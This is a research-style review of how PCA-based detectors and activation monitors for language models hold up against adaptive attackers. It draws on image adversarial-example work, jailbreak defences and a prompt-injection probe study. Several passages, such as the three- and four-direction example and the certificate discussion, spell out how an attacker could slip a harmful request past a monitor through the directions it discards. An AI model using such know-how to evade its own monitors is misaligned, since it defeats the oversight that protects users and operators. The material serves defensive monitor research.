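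Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, tested this idea on handwritten digits by comparing ordinary PCA with a sparse version. The sparse version kept about 5% of the weights in each component, so each component used only a few pixels. Under a one-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.1, accuracy fell below 80% with ordinary PCA but stayed above 95% with sparse PCA. When the limit was 0.2, accuracy was close to chance with ordinary PCA and about 70% with sparse PCA. Both versions used between 100 and 200 components, so the number of dimensions cannot explain the difference. Keeping more components did slightly reduce robustness, which fits the view that projection limits the attacker, but the study did not test a classifier without projection.

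PCA can also make a classifier less robust. In *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*, Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025) added a PCA step to image classifiers and then trained them on attacked inputs (adversarial training). They widened the networks to make up for the smaller input and let the attacker account for the projection. Accuracy dropped markedly on both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, with and without an attack. Adversarially trained networks used directions that were less like the principal components than the directions ordinary networks used.

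This is consistent with the 2017 argument, which concerns ordinary training, where classifiers put large weights on low-variance components because nothing penalises the resulting fragility. Adversarial training adds that penalty, so the network can already learn which directions are safe to use, and PCA may remove useful ones.

One defence for language models removes the components that PCA would keep. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defense without Adversarial Defense*, take the final-layer vectors for all the tokens in a sentence and subtract the direction that dominates them. They then fine-tune the model with this step included. On a test of sentiment in film reviews, the accuracy of BERT, an older language model, rose from 6.3% to 30.4% under a word-substitution attack and fell from 92.1% to 90.9% on unaltered reviews. With the newer Qwen2.5, accuracy under the same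 attack rose only from 5.7% to 9.1%, or to 13.2% when they removed three components.

This method is only loosely comparable to ordinary PCA, because it finds a new dominant direction for each sentence, whereas a monitor fits its components once to a large sample. It also changes how the model combines the token vectors. Still, its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that attackers mainly exploit low-variance directions in text models. That idea comes from images, where changes can be tiny. When an attacker substitutes a word, the size of the change in the activation depends on the new word, and the change may lie largely in the high-variance directions.

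### Projection in a language model and in a detector

Darabi, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *EigenShield*, apply the defensive idea to current language models, and to models that also take images. Their method projects the vectors that represent the input and gives the model only the result. To decide which directions to keep, they estimate the largest variance that pure noise would produce in a sample of the same size:

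σ²(1 + √c)²

where σ² is the true variance of the noise and c is the number of dimensions divided by the number of samples. With as many samples as dimensions, noise alone can appear to have four times its true variance. The method considers only directions above this limit, and then drops those that score worst on a measure of stability.

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the defence reduced the share of jailbreak attempts that produced harmful output from 55.6% to 4.2%. The share fell from 85.7% to 16.9% for GCG, an automated search for text that breaks a model's safety training, and from 89.5% to 21.1% for AutoBreach, another automated attack. The paper describes these attacks as adaptive, but it also predicts that the defence will prompt stronger ones designed to evade the projection.

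The defence assumes that the effect of an attack is mostly at right angles to the retained directions. When this held exactly in a simulation by Darabi and colleagues, projection cut the attack's success rate from 80% to 5%. The rate was 20% when the angle between the attack directions and the retained directions was 60 degrees, and 45% when it was 30 degrees. Darabi and colleagues acknowledge that no method of this kind can stop an attack that lies within the retained directions.

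EigenShield alters what the model computes, so it is a projected model and not a monitor. Of these defences, the one in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (Lo, Oza and Patel, 2021) is the closest to a monitor. The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It trains only on normal images, such as pictures of the digit 8, so it should reconstruct other digits badly, and the reconstruction error is used as the anomaly score. The attacker alters anomalous images to lower their scores and normal images to raise theirs.

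On handwritten digits, this attack reduced the detector's AUROC from 96.4% to 5.1%. Adversarial training raised it to 35.7%, and adding PCA to the compressed representation raised it further to 70.6%. PCA also slightly improved the detector's performance on unaltered images. Two attacks designed with knowledge of the PCA step did no better than the standard one. On CIFAR-10, however, the AUROC under attack was 24.6%, worse than guessing, even with both defences.

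PCA helped adversarial training here, but it hurt in the experiments by Rao and colleagues. Lo and colleagues offer a plausible reason. A classifier must preserve the differences among many classes, while their detector only has to represent normal images, so it can lose far more information without harm.

This result supports the view that projection can make a detector's verdict harder to manipulate, but the detector does not use a retained-only score. Its score compares the image's reconstruction from the retained PCA components with the complete original image. The reconstruction omits an anomaly that those components cannot express, which increases the error. In this respect the score is more like a residual score.

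### From a projected classifier to a projected monitor

In Pfrommer and colleagues' system, the projection comes before the decision that the attacker wants to change, so anything the projection removes cannot affect that decision. A PCA monitor does not limit the model in this way, because the model still receives the full activation.

The two settings also differ in whether a perturbation can change the correct answer. A photograph of a frog with faint noise added is still a photograph of a frog, so a classifier should give the same answer as before. A monitor has to judge what the model is doing. If a shift in the discarded subspace makes the model comply with a harmful request that it would have refused, the correct verdict changes, and a monitor that gives the same score because it does not use that subspace is wrong.

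Both failures have names in research on image classifiers. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that deep networks are too sensitive to task-irrelevant changes and too invariant to many task-relevant ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) treats both as kinds of adversarial example. An invariance-based example changes the true label but not the classifier's answer, and a sensitivity-based example does the reverse. An attack through the discarded subspace of a PCA monitor is an invariance-based example, with the model's behaviour as the true label.

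Jacobsen (2019) reports in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that image classifiers trained to resist small changes were more vulnerable than undefended classifiers to invariance-based examples, in which the correct answer changes but the classifier's answer doesn't. The invariance came from training, not projection, so the result doesn't measure the risk for a PCA monitor. It does show that keeping a classifier's answer constant over a larger region helps only if the correct answer is also constant there.

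Whether a certificate helps a monitor therefore depends on where the attacker starts. Suppose an operator used Pfrommer and colleagues' method to certify a PCA monitor's verdicts with radius R. If the monitor has flagged an activation, the attacker cannot remove the flag by moving the activation through the discarded subspace, and has to shift the retained coordinates by more than R. If the monitor has passed an activation, the guarantee helps the attacker, because the monitor will keep passing that activation however far it moves through the discarded subspace.

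Adding a fourth direction to the example with three directions shows both effects. The third direction had a variance of 0.01, and a shift of 1 along it raised the model's tendency to comply by 5. The fourth also has a variance of 0.01 but has no effect on the model's behavior. A probe on the full activation might still learn a weight of 5 on the fourth direction, because that direction happened to separate the harmful and harmless training examples. An attacker whose harmful request already works could then shift the activation by −1 along the fourth direction, lowering the probe's score by 5 without affecting the model's compliance.

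PCA would prevent that evasion by removing the fourth direction from the probe's input. But it would also remove the third direction, so the probe could not detect an attack there. The two directions have the same variance, so PCA cannot separate the fourth, which only makes the probe fragile, from the third, which drives the model's behaviour. Whether PCA does more to protect the probe or to hide attacks from it depends on how strongly the model responds to the directions that PCA discards.

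An operator could remove the mismatch by projecting the model's activations too, so that the model and the monitor lose the same directions. EigenShield does something similar at the model's input. But the model would also lose whatever it used those directions for, which may include much of its ordinary ability.

Even for an activation that the monitor has already flagged, the guarantee would be of little use against changes to the prompt. Pfrommer and colleagues apply PCA to pixels, so δ is exactly what the attacker adds to the image. A user of a language model can only change words, and changing one word could move the retained coordinates by more than R. To promise that no small edit to a prompt will remove a flag, an operator would also need an upper limit on how far each permitted edit can move U'h.

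## The view that the number of dimensions matters little against an adaptive attacker

Some researchers doubt that a detector's choice of directions matters much. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for an input that fools the model and also scores low on the detector. They think such inputs exist whether the detector uses the top principal components, the discarded ones or all of them. The main evidence comes from image classifiers, where several teams proposed PCA-based detectors and others soon evaded them.

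### Detecting attacks by their low-variance components

An adversarial image is an ordinary image with a small added change that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, observed that these changes put unusual weight on low-ranked principal components. To measure this, they divided each PCA coordinate by its standard deviation on normal images, a step known as whitening:

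zᵢ = yᵢ / √λᵢ

Their score was the variance of the whitened coordinates past a cutoff. They used coordinates 2,500 to 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and 700 to 784 for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. The Mahalanobis distance sums the squares of these same coordinates, zᵢ, so the score resembles a Mahalanobis distance over only the discarded directions, whereas a retained-only score uses only the directions that are kept.

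The AUROC was 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a third set of photographs when the attack changed the image in one large step. When the attack took many small steps, the AUROC stayed at 100% on MNIST but fell to about 92% to 93% on the other two.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade their own detector, using an attack that had to keep the detector's score within one standard deviation of the average for clean images. The attack found no adversarial images on MNIST and failed for 92% of the images on CIFAR-10. They still conceded that "any narrow metric can be gamed" and recommended combining several detectors.

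Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, found a similar pattern inside a network. They applied PCA to the activations at one layer of VGG, an image classifier, using 50,000 normal images and 4,000 adversarial ones. The two groups overlapped along the top two components. But some adversarial images lay five or ten standard deviations from the mean along components ranked in the thousands, and a classifier trained on these components separated the groups with over 99% accuracy.

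Li and Li abandoned that classifier anyway. The low-ranked components had almost no effect on the network's output, so an attacker who knew about the detector could remove the traces of the attack from them and still cause a wrong output.

### The border pixels of MNIST

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten published detectors, three of which used PCA. They reproduced the MNIST result and looked for its cause. MNIST digits are centered, so the border pixels are almost always zero. The last 74 principal components lie almost entirely on those pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. Typical attacks make the border pixels slightly positive, which doesn't happen in normal digits.

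Hendrycks and Gimpel's score for MNIST used roughly the last 85 components, so most of it came from these 74. This would also explain why their paper reports that every image from the one-step attack was more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average. Whitening divides by a standard deviation of practically zero, so even a faint grey border produces an enormous score.

The same artefact may be why their attempt at evasion failed on MNIST. Their search used a step size of 1/255 of the pixel range, which is huge compared with the normal variation at the border. A search that overshoots at every step can fail to find evasive images even if they exist.

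On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between adversarial and natural images, although Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported an AUROC of 92.8% against an iterative attack. The size of the changes may explain part of the gap, since smaller changes leave smaller traces. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, the iterative attack made changes with a length of about 0.43, and a one-step attack could reach about 2.2. Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest change that works, and its changes averaged 0.17 on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. This comparison is rough because the two studies also used different networks and summarised the components differently.

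### Attacks confined to the top components

Carlini and Wagner then produced adversarial images that differed from the originals only in the top k components. The low-variance detector did not flag them because changes inside the retained subspace do not affect it, just as they do not affect the residual score.

The emphasis on low-ranked components therefore came from attackers who had no reason to avoid them, and adversarial images don't have to show it. A detector that depends on this emphasis works only until attackers learn of it.

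Carlini and Wagner also tested the claim, made earlier that year in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, that projection makes a classifier harder to fool. They trained 26 small networks on MNIST, each using a different number of components between 9 and 784, and measured the average change an attacker with full knowledge of the projection needed to fool each one. The number of components did matter in this test, as the network on 25 was the most robust and took a change nearly 3 times as large to fool as the same kind of network on all 784.

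But an undefended convolutional network was even more robust, and more accurate. To separate the effect of projection from that of the architecture, Carlini and Wagner projected each image onto its top components, turned the result back into an image and trained a convolutional network on it. This network reached 99% accuracy with 25 or more components, but it was no more robust than one trained on the original images.

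*Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* suggests that its own gain on a convolutional network was marginal because PCA removes local detail that such networks need. Another possibility, which neither study tested, is that convolutional networks already put less weight on low-variance components, so removing those components would gain little.

### Detectors that read hidden layers

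After abandoning the low-ranked components, Li and Li built a detector with one stage per convolutional layer. Each stage summarises the layer's PCA coordinates, along with extreme and percentile values, and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The detector accepts an image as soon as any stage judges it normal and passes the rest to the next stage, so it flags an image only if every stage does. On VGG it classified about 91% of images correctly.

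Carlini and Wagner rebuilt this detector for smaller networks and trained it on images from their own, stronger attack. The first stage detected 62% of adversarial images on MNIST and 56% on CIFAR-10, while wrongly flagging 37% and 40% of normal images. They also report that the full detector wrongly flagged 92% of normal images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10, but they describe it as flagging an image if any stage does, whereas Li and Li's detector flags an image only if every stage does. Under Li and Li's rule, later stages can only remove flags, so with the same first stage the full detector would raise fewer false alarms but detect at most 62% of the attacks on MNIST and 56% on CIFAR-10.

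The attacker in this test did not know about the detector, so the result is not evidence about adaptive attacks. It shows how much a detector's measured performance can depend on the attack used to test it. Discarded directions cannot explain the failure either, because Li and Li's summary uses the PCA coordinates for all of a layer's filters.

A better test of adaptation involved a detector by Metzen and colleagues, a small neural network that reads activations from inside a CIFAR-10 classifier without any PCA. It detected 99% of simple attacks. Carlini and Wagner then optimised images against the classifier and the detector together, and the resulting images fooled both. The changes to the images were 34% larger on average than without the detector, but still invisible to a person. The attack worked even though the detector had access to every direction at its layer.

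All ten detectors failed against an attacker who knew them fully. The most resistant one switched off random parts of the network and checked whether the answer stayed the same, so it didn't depend on a choice of directions. On CIFAR-10, it forced the attacker to change images about five times as much, but the changes were still imperceptible.

### Why reading every direction may not be enough

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a general way to defeat detectors of adversarial images. The attacker alters an image until its activations at some layer match those of a normal image from another class. If the match is close, any smooth score computed from that layer will be close to the normal image's score, whether the score uses ten directions or all of them. The classifier also gives the wrong answer, because its later layers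 receive nearly the same input as they would from the normal image.

This argument carries over only partly to a monitor of harmful requests. An exact match in activations gives someone attacking an image classifier the wrong answer they wanted. But if a harmful prompt to a language model produced exactly the same activations as a harmless one, at every token of the monitored layer, the later layers would compute the same next token for both prompts. The attacker would then not get the behaviour they wanted, at least at first.

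To evade a monitor that uses the full activation, an attacker has to find activations that differ from harmless ones but still score low. That may be easy, since a linear probe measures only one direction. But if the monitor uses PCA, the attacker can also match a harmless prompt on every retained component and differ from it only in the discarded ones. So the number of dimensions could matter more for activation monitors than it did for detectors of adversarial images.

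There is also a theoretical result. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, considers a detector that either classifies an image correctly or rejects it, for every change of size up to ε. He shows how to turn it into a classifier that answers correctly for every change up to ε/2, without ever rejecting:

1. Run the detector on the altered image, and return its answer if it accepts.
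2. If it rejects, search all images within ε/2 of the altered one for an image that it accepts, and return the answer for that image.

The search always succeeds, because the original image is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Every image in the search is within ε of the original, by the triangle inequality, so the detector's answer for any accepted image is correct.

The search would take far too long in practice, but it needs no extra training data, so the result is a useful check on published claims. If a detector handles 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when each pixel can change by 8/255, then a classifier exists with 90% accuracy when each pixel can change by 4/255. The best known classifier then reached about 79%. Of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied a classifier far better than any known at the time.

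The proof makes no assumption about how the detector works, so its limit applies even if the detector uses a better subspace. It does assume that the attacker makes a small change that doesn't alter the correct answer. A monitor for misuse usually has to recognise a request that is harmful as a whole, not a slightly altered harmless one, and the theorem places no direct limit on that task.

Reducing the number of dimensions may not limit the attacker much either. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) offers a theoretical explanation for why changes along a single direction were highly effective against image classifiers in earlier experiments. The direction in those experiments came from the classifier's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes, and not from the variance of the data, so a monitor that keeps 100 components may or may not keep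 such a direction.

### What the image experiments leave open

Defenders of projection can answer that a detector can be useful without being unbeatable. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* aims to increase the distance between a normal image and the nearest adversarial one, and says that successful attacks are therefore no objection. By that standard, projection succeeded on the small MNIST network, with a threefold gain, but failed on the convolutional network, with no gain. Steunou and colleagues likewise describe the number of components as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

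Attackers face different limits with language models than with images. A large change to an image may become visible, which can defeat the purpose of the attack. A user who wants help with a cyberattack doesn't care whether the prompt looks strange, but is limited by the computation, failed attempts and information about the monitor that the attack requires. Aremu and colleagues try to increase the information an attacker needs by using a secret key, so that an attack developed on a substitute monitor with a different key may fail on the real one.

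The image experiments were also small. Carlini and Wagner tested PCA on images with 784 or 3,072 numbers, and they warn that MNIST results may not hold on CIFAR-10. One detector that worked comparatively well on MNIST was useless on CIFAR-10. Language models differ from CIFAR-10 far more than CIFAR-10 differs from MNIST, and the difference could favour the attacker or the defender. Text gives the attacker less precise control, but the new prompt doesn't have to resemble the old one.

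A more basic objection is that attacks in the top components don't show that the low-ranked components are safe to ignore. They show that an attacker can succeed without changing the low-ranked components, which defeats a detector that reads only those. In the earlier example with three directions, the attacker could escape detection only through the discarded one. Even if both kinds of attack work, the attacker can choose the easier one, and PCA may be the reason it is easy.

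To measure this, an experimenter would have to attack, with equal effort, two monitors that differ only in whether they use PCA. Carlini and Wagner made this comparison for digit classifiers, but not for detectors.

### How later studies treated adaptive attackers

Carlini and Wagner recommended that anyone proposing a detector test it with the strongest known attacks, show that an attacker who knows about the detector still fails, and report the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate. They also asked for results on datasets other than MNIST.

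Some later work on PCA did not follow this advice. *Efficient detection of adversarial images* (2020) describes a detector that randomly changes an image along its least significant components and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. The paper assumes that adversarial noise lies mainly in those components, including on CIFAR-10, where Carlini and Wagner had found no such pattern.

Jere, Herbig and colleagues (2020), in *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples*, applied PCA to the rows of a single photograph. They rebuilt the photograph from fewer and fewer components and recorded when the classifier's prediction changed. This method detected adversarial images with 93.36% accuracy across three networks and three attacks. The attacks had full access to the classifier, but none was designed to evade the detector. The paper cites Carlini and Wagner as having shown that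 PCA is an effective defence on small datasets, but they concluded nearly the opposite.

In the wider field of defences for image classifiers, Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defences whose designers tested them against adaptive attackers rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet they circumvented all 13 recent defences they examined. Designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one.

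A failed attack is weak evidence that a defence is robust unless the attack was capable of succeeding. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing the attack on a modified version of the defence for which a successful adversarial input is certain to exist. If the attack doesn't find one, it is too weak to test the original defence. For detectors, the paper adds a second test, in which the attack has to find an adversarial input that the detector does flag. Hendrycks and Gimpel's unsuccessful search on MNIST needs this kind of check.

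Research on language models has repeated some of this history. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, bypassed 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed 11 evaluations of detectors that look for signs of an attack in an AI agent's record of actions. Only one of the evaluations had tested an adaptive attacker, and the paper's own experiments assume an attacker who doesn't adapt.

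Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a PCA-based monitor of a language model against an adaptive attacker in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*. They reduced the activations of Qwen3-4B, an open model, from 2,560 dimensions to 128 principal components, which kept about 90% of the variance, and trained a linear probe on these components to detect prompt injections. The probe's AUROC was 99.3%, and it detected all the disguised attacks in the test, including text with letters replaced by numbers. When an attacker with full access optimised the prompt against the probe's score, detection at a 5% false-positive rate fell from 100% to 48%, and the model still followed the injected instructions.

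The monitor had near-perfect results on ordinary attacks but missed about half of the adaptive ones. Wen and colleagues did not run the same attack on a probe with all 2,560 dimensions, so PCA's effect on the drop is unknown. If the number of dimensions matters little, the drop would be about as large without PCA. But discarding the other 2,432 directions could have made the attack easier.

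## Does a model's behaviour depend on the directions PCA discards?

The first condition for a real vulnerability is that the model responds to the directions PCA discards. Several recent studies bear on this, although most were about compressing or interpreting language models rather than attacking them.

### Projecting a language model's own activations

The most direct test applies PCA inside the model, so that its later layers lose the same directions a monitor would. *Variance Is Not Importance* reports such a test on GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 768-dimensional activations. After layer 3, two directions held 90% of the variance. The experiment kept only the top principal components in layers 3 to 8 and measured the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text.

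Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If p₁, …, pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/47 would have a perplexity of 47. Guessing evenly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a perplexity of 50,257.

| Directions kept | Share of variance kept | Perplexity |
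|---|---|---|
| 768 (no projection) | 100% | 47 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |

Removing 0.1% of the variance cut the typical probability of the correct token to a third of its original value, and removing 5% cut it to 1/73.

The figures probably overstate the effect of one projection at one layer. Each block adds its output to the activation it receives, so an error made in block 3 is still there in block 8, and every later block receives inputs unlike those in its training. These errors build up quickly. In another experiment in the same paper, replacing the last block of Mistral 7B with a linear approximation raised perplexity by only 1.71, but five replacements in sequence raised it by 151.

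The samples were also small. The paper fitted its components on 8,192 tokens and measured perplexity on 16 passages, all from the same collection of Wikipedia articles. It recommends at least 1,000 passages for serious use. Sampling error can't plausibly explain a 73-fold rise, but I would not rely on the exact values. The perplexity test also covers only one small model.

A second test, on Mistral 7B, used canonical correlation analysis to find the directions at a middle block that best predict the activations at the last one. The top 128 predictive directions and the top 128 principal components overlapped by only 4%. Two random sets of 128 directions in 4,096 dimensions would overlap by about 3% on the usual measure, so PCA found the predictive directions barely better than chance. Yet the predictive directions forecast the final activations only 23% better than the same number of principal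 components did, so the high-variance directions evidently carried a good deal of useful information too.

### Importance, sensitivity and what an attacker needs

The paper explains these results with its formula for a direction's importance, variance times sensitivity. It measures sensitivity by adding random noise along one principal component at a time, with a standard deviation of 1% of the activation's length, and recording the change in the probability of the next token. Average sensitivity across tokens was about the same for all 768 directions of GPT-2.

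If sensitivity is uniform, the formula makes importance proportional to variance, so importance is concentrated in the same few directions. The formula therefore doesn't support the conclusion in *Variance Is Not Importance* that importance must be spread broadly, with no direction safe to discard. The perplexity results suggest that importance is not concentrated in those few directions, so one of the two factors, variance or sensitivity, must be a poor summary. Variance computed over all tokens can come mostly from a handful of them, and a test with faint noise may miss the effect of removing a component entirely.

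Uniform sensitivity would be enough for an attacker, even if normal inputs vary little along the discarded directions. Variance matters for normal behaviour because it describes how far normal inputs move the activation. An attacker chooses the shift, so its effect depends on its length and the model's sensitivity, not on the variance. If a monitor keeps 100 of GPT-2's 768 directions, shifts along the other 668 would, on average, change the output as much as equally long shifts along those 100. However, the measurement covers any change in the next-token probability, and an attacker needs a particular one.

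### Why "90% of the variance" can mean very little

Language models produce massive activations, which *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes as extreme values that a handful of tokens take in a few coordinates. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) identifies them as the main reason activations in the middle layers appear to collapse towards very few directions. The special token that marks the start of a text contributes most to this effect.

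Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so one such token can outweigh all the others. Suppose a passage has 256 tokens, and 255 of their activations lie about 10 units from the mean while one lies 1,000 units away. The outlier accounts for about 97.5% of the variance. If a designer keeps just enough principal components to explain 90% of the variance, only one is kept, and it mostly separates that token from the rest.

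Massive activations have little to do with the content of the text. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, the model's rescaling steps turn them into nearly constant vectors, which work like extra fixed parameters. The model depends on these vectors, but they give a monitor almost no information about a particular request.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that the top component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. Leaving out the first token of each text, which had a large effect in GPT-2, also cut the top component's share in Llama-3.1-8B from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%, so a designer can't rely on that fix without checking.

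A short calculation shows what a variance target then means. Suppose the top component holds a share w of the variance and the monitor keeps a total share T, which is larger than w. Of the variance outside the top component, it discards

(1 − T) / (1 − w)

In Gemma-2-9B, the top component accounts for 70% of the variance, so a target of keeping 90% discards a third of the variance outside that component. In Llama-3.1-8B, with the first token included, the top component alone meets a 90% target, and even a 99% target discards about a third of the remaining variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, one component meets both targets. The same problem occurred with the paper's sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rebuild activations from a small number of learned features. The autoencoders for Qwen explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the top component.

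This explains only some of the damage in the GPT-2 experiment. If the top two directions held 90% of the variance there, the eight that held 95% kept only about half of the remaining variance, which makes the collapse less surprising. But the 256 directions that held 99.9% kept about 99% of the remaining variance, and perplexity still tripled. Unless the compounding across six blocks explains the whole rise, GPT-2 depended on directions with very little variance.

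### Prediction and variance in larger models

Guda studied 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation and a stored vector for that token. Guda calls the highest-scoring token's vector the prediction direction, and measured its angle to the main axes of variance in the ten instruction-tuned models.

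Averaged over layers, the angle between the prediction direction and the PCA axis was 83.8° on questions with a one-token answer, 86.7° on story openings and 85.8° on a mixed set that included code and several languages. At the final layer, it was about 73°, 82° and 81° respectively. At 85°, a step of length 1 along the prediction direction moves the activation by only 0.09 along the PCA axis, so PCA doesn't identify the direction that determines the next token.

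Guda reads the near-right angles as a sign that most of the variation in a model's activations has little effect on its prediction. The angles alone are weak evidence for that, because the angle between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is usually within two degrees of 90°.

The interventions are more informative. Guda separated out the prediction direction, then two successive groups of high-variance directions that together contained at most 28, and treated the thousands left over as a remainder. Scrambling the remainder at an early layer, without changing its length, shifted the next-token distribution by an average of 2.8 nats, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. Scrambling either high-variance group shifted it by about 0.05 nats at most.

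When Guda scrambled the remainder while the models were writing, only 6% of the answers stayed the same. Another 74% were minor reframings, 15% took a different stance or mode, and 2.5% broke down. Most of the changed answers were still coherent, so disturbing these directions can redirect a model without ruining its output. That is closer to what an attacker wants than the sharp rise in perplexity in GPT-2.

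Much of the remainder's effect comes from its size. Halving its length, across thousands of dimensions, changed the output about as much as completely scrambling about four high-variance directions. The remainder also doesn't represent what a typical monitor discards, because a monitor with 100 components would read the highest-variance part of it.

In another test, Guda rotated 12 high-variance directions at every generation step, about 70% of the way through the network. The answer changed at its first token for 64% of prompts, while rotating 12 random directions mostly left an equivalent answer. This is weaker evidence for PCA than it seems, because a rotation can only redirect what is already in the activation. Twelve random directions contain very little of an activation, so rotating them hardly changes it. The test therefore measures something like variance times sensitivity, and an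 attacker who can push activations further than normal inputs do isn't limited by the variance.

An attacker's shift at one layer may not survive to the output. Guda rotated the high-variance group once, by about 100°, at an early layer, and the later layers of the seven conventional models brought it back to within two degrees of its original orientation. The other three, mixture-of-experts models that use only some of their parameters for each token, recovered less fully. Guda did not report the same recovery for low-variance directions.

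### When a few components do carry the structure

Some experiments support the designers who trust the top components. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on sequences generated by five independent hidden processes. Tracking every combination of the processes' states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take 10. After training, about 10 of the 120 available dimensions held 95% of the variance in the activations, and a linear map recovered the state of each process from the activations.

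In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) used a single hidden process with three states. An ideal predictor of its output would keep a running probability for each state, and these probabilities form an intricate pattern inside a triangle. PCA on the model's final activations showed nearly the same pattern.

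A monitor that kept only the top components of these models' activations would lose little that mattered for prediction. But the data contain only a few hidden variables, all of which always matter, so every important feature also varies a lot. Ordinary text, by contrast, also has many rare features, which PCA tends to drop. Shai and colleagues suggest that such simple structure may persist in models trained on complex data, but their synthetic sequences cannot establish this.

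Evidence from models trained on real text is mixed. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, looked for important directions in the weights instead of the activations. The method adds up how strongly the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, read from and write to each direction. From the ten strongest directions, it picks the two most closely tied to a token's position in the text. In six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, deleting those two directions at every layer removed 82% to 96% of the model's ability to copy a repeated sequence of random tokens, compared with at most 3% for two random directions.

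Deleting the top two principal components did comparable harm, removing 78% to 89% of the copying ability in five of the models and 42% in the sixth. In the three GPT-2 models, it also damaged ordinary text prediction much more than deleting Wang's pair did. High-variance directions clearly affect the models' behaviour, even when massive activations produce them.

Wang compared the pair of directions only with the top two principal components, so the experiment does not show that PCA would discard the pair. A monitor that keeps 100 components might retain both directions. In Pythia-6.9B, one direction in the plane of Wang's pair lay only about 34° from the plane of the top two components. Wang also cites work by Tang and colleagues on Llama-3-8B, in which about 70 dimensions carried most of the effect of the examples in a prompt. Tang and colleagues chose those dimensions using task labels,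 so their result shows that a small subspace can suffice, but not that PCA would find it.

### Why a network may respond to directions its data never use

Deleting or scrambling a direction tests whether the model's normal behaviour depends on it. Even if it doesn't, the direction could still be useful to an attacker, and there is some theory about when that happens.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, analyse a network with m hidden units that computes

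N(x) = u₁ max(0, w₁·x) + … + uₘ max(0, wₘ·x)

and classifies an input by the sign of N(x). They assume that all the data lie exactly in a subspace of the d-dimensional input space, that the weights w start at random values of a standard size, and that training changes only those weights and not the u's.

Training then adjusts each w by adding multiples of the training inputs, all of which lie in the data subspace. The part of w at right angles to that subspace never changes from its random starting value. It has no effect on normal inputs, but it does respond to an input that leaves the subspace. If ℓ of the d dimensions lie outside the subspace and k of the m hidden units are active, the gradient of the output in those outside directions has a length of at least

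√(kℓ / 2md)

with high probability. Suppose half the units are active and the data occupy 100 of 4,096 dimensions. The bound is then about 0.49, so a small shift in the best outside direction changes the output by at least 0.49 per unit of length. If that rate held, a shift of about 10 would cancel an output of 5. Inputs in this setting have a typical length of about 64.

A large gradient doesn't guarantee that a longer shift will work, so Melamed and colleagues prove a second theorem, which shows that a shift outside the subspace can reverse the classification. The shift has the same direction for every input, but the length required varies. The theorem has a demanding condition, ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d), where d is the number of input dimensions, ℓ is the number the data don't use, and m is the number of hidden units. If the data use 100 of 4,096 dimensions, the condition allows only about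 ten hidden units. Melamed and colleagues regard this as a limitation of their proof, and in their experiments the effect also appeared in deeper networks.

Starting from smaller random weights should reduce this vulnerability because it leaves smaller weights in the unused directions after training. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each training step, should help for the same reason. In a test on handwritten digits projected onto 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights made attacks outside the data subspace harder and had almost no effect on attacks within it.

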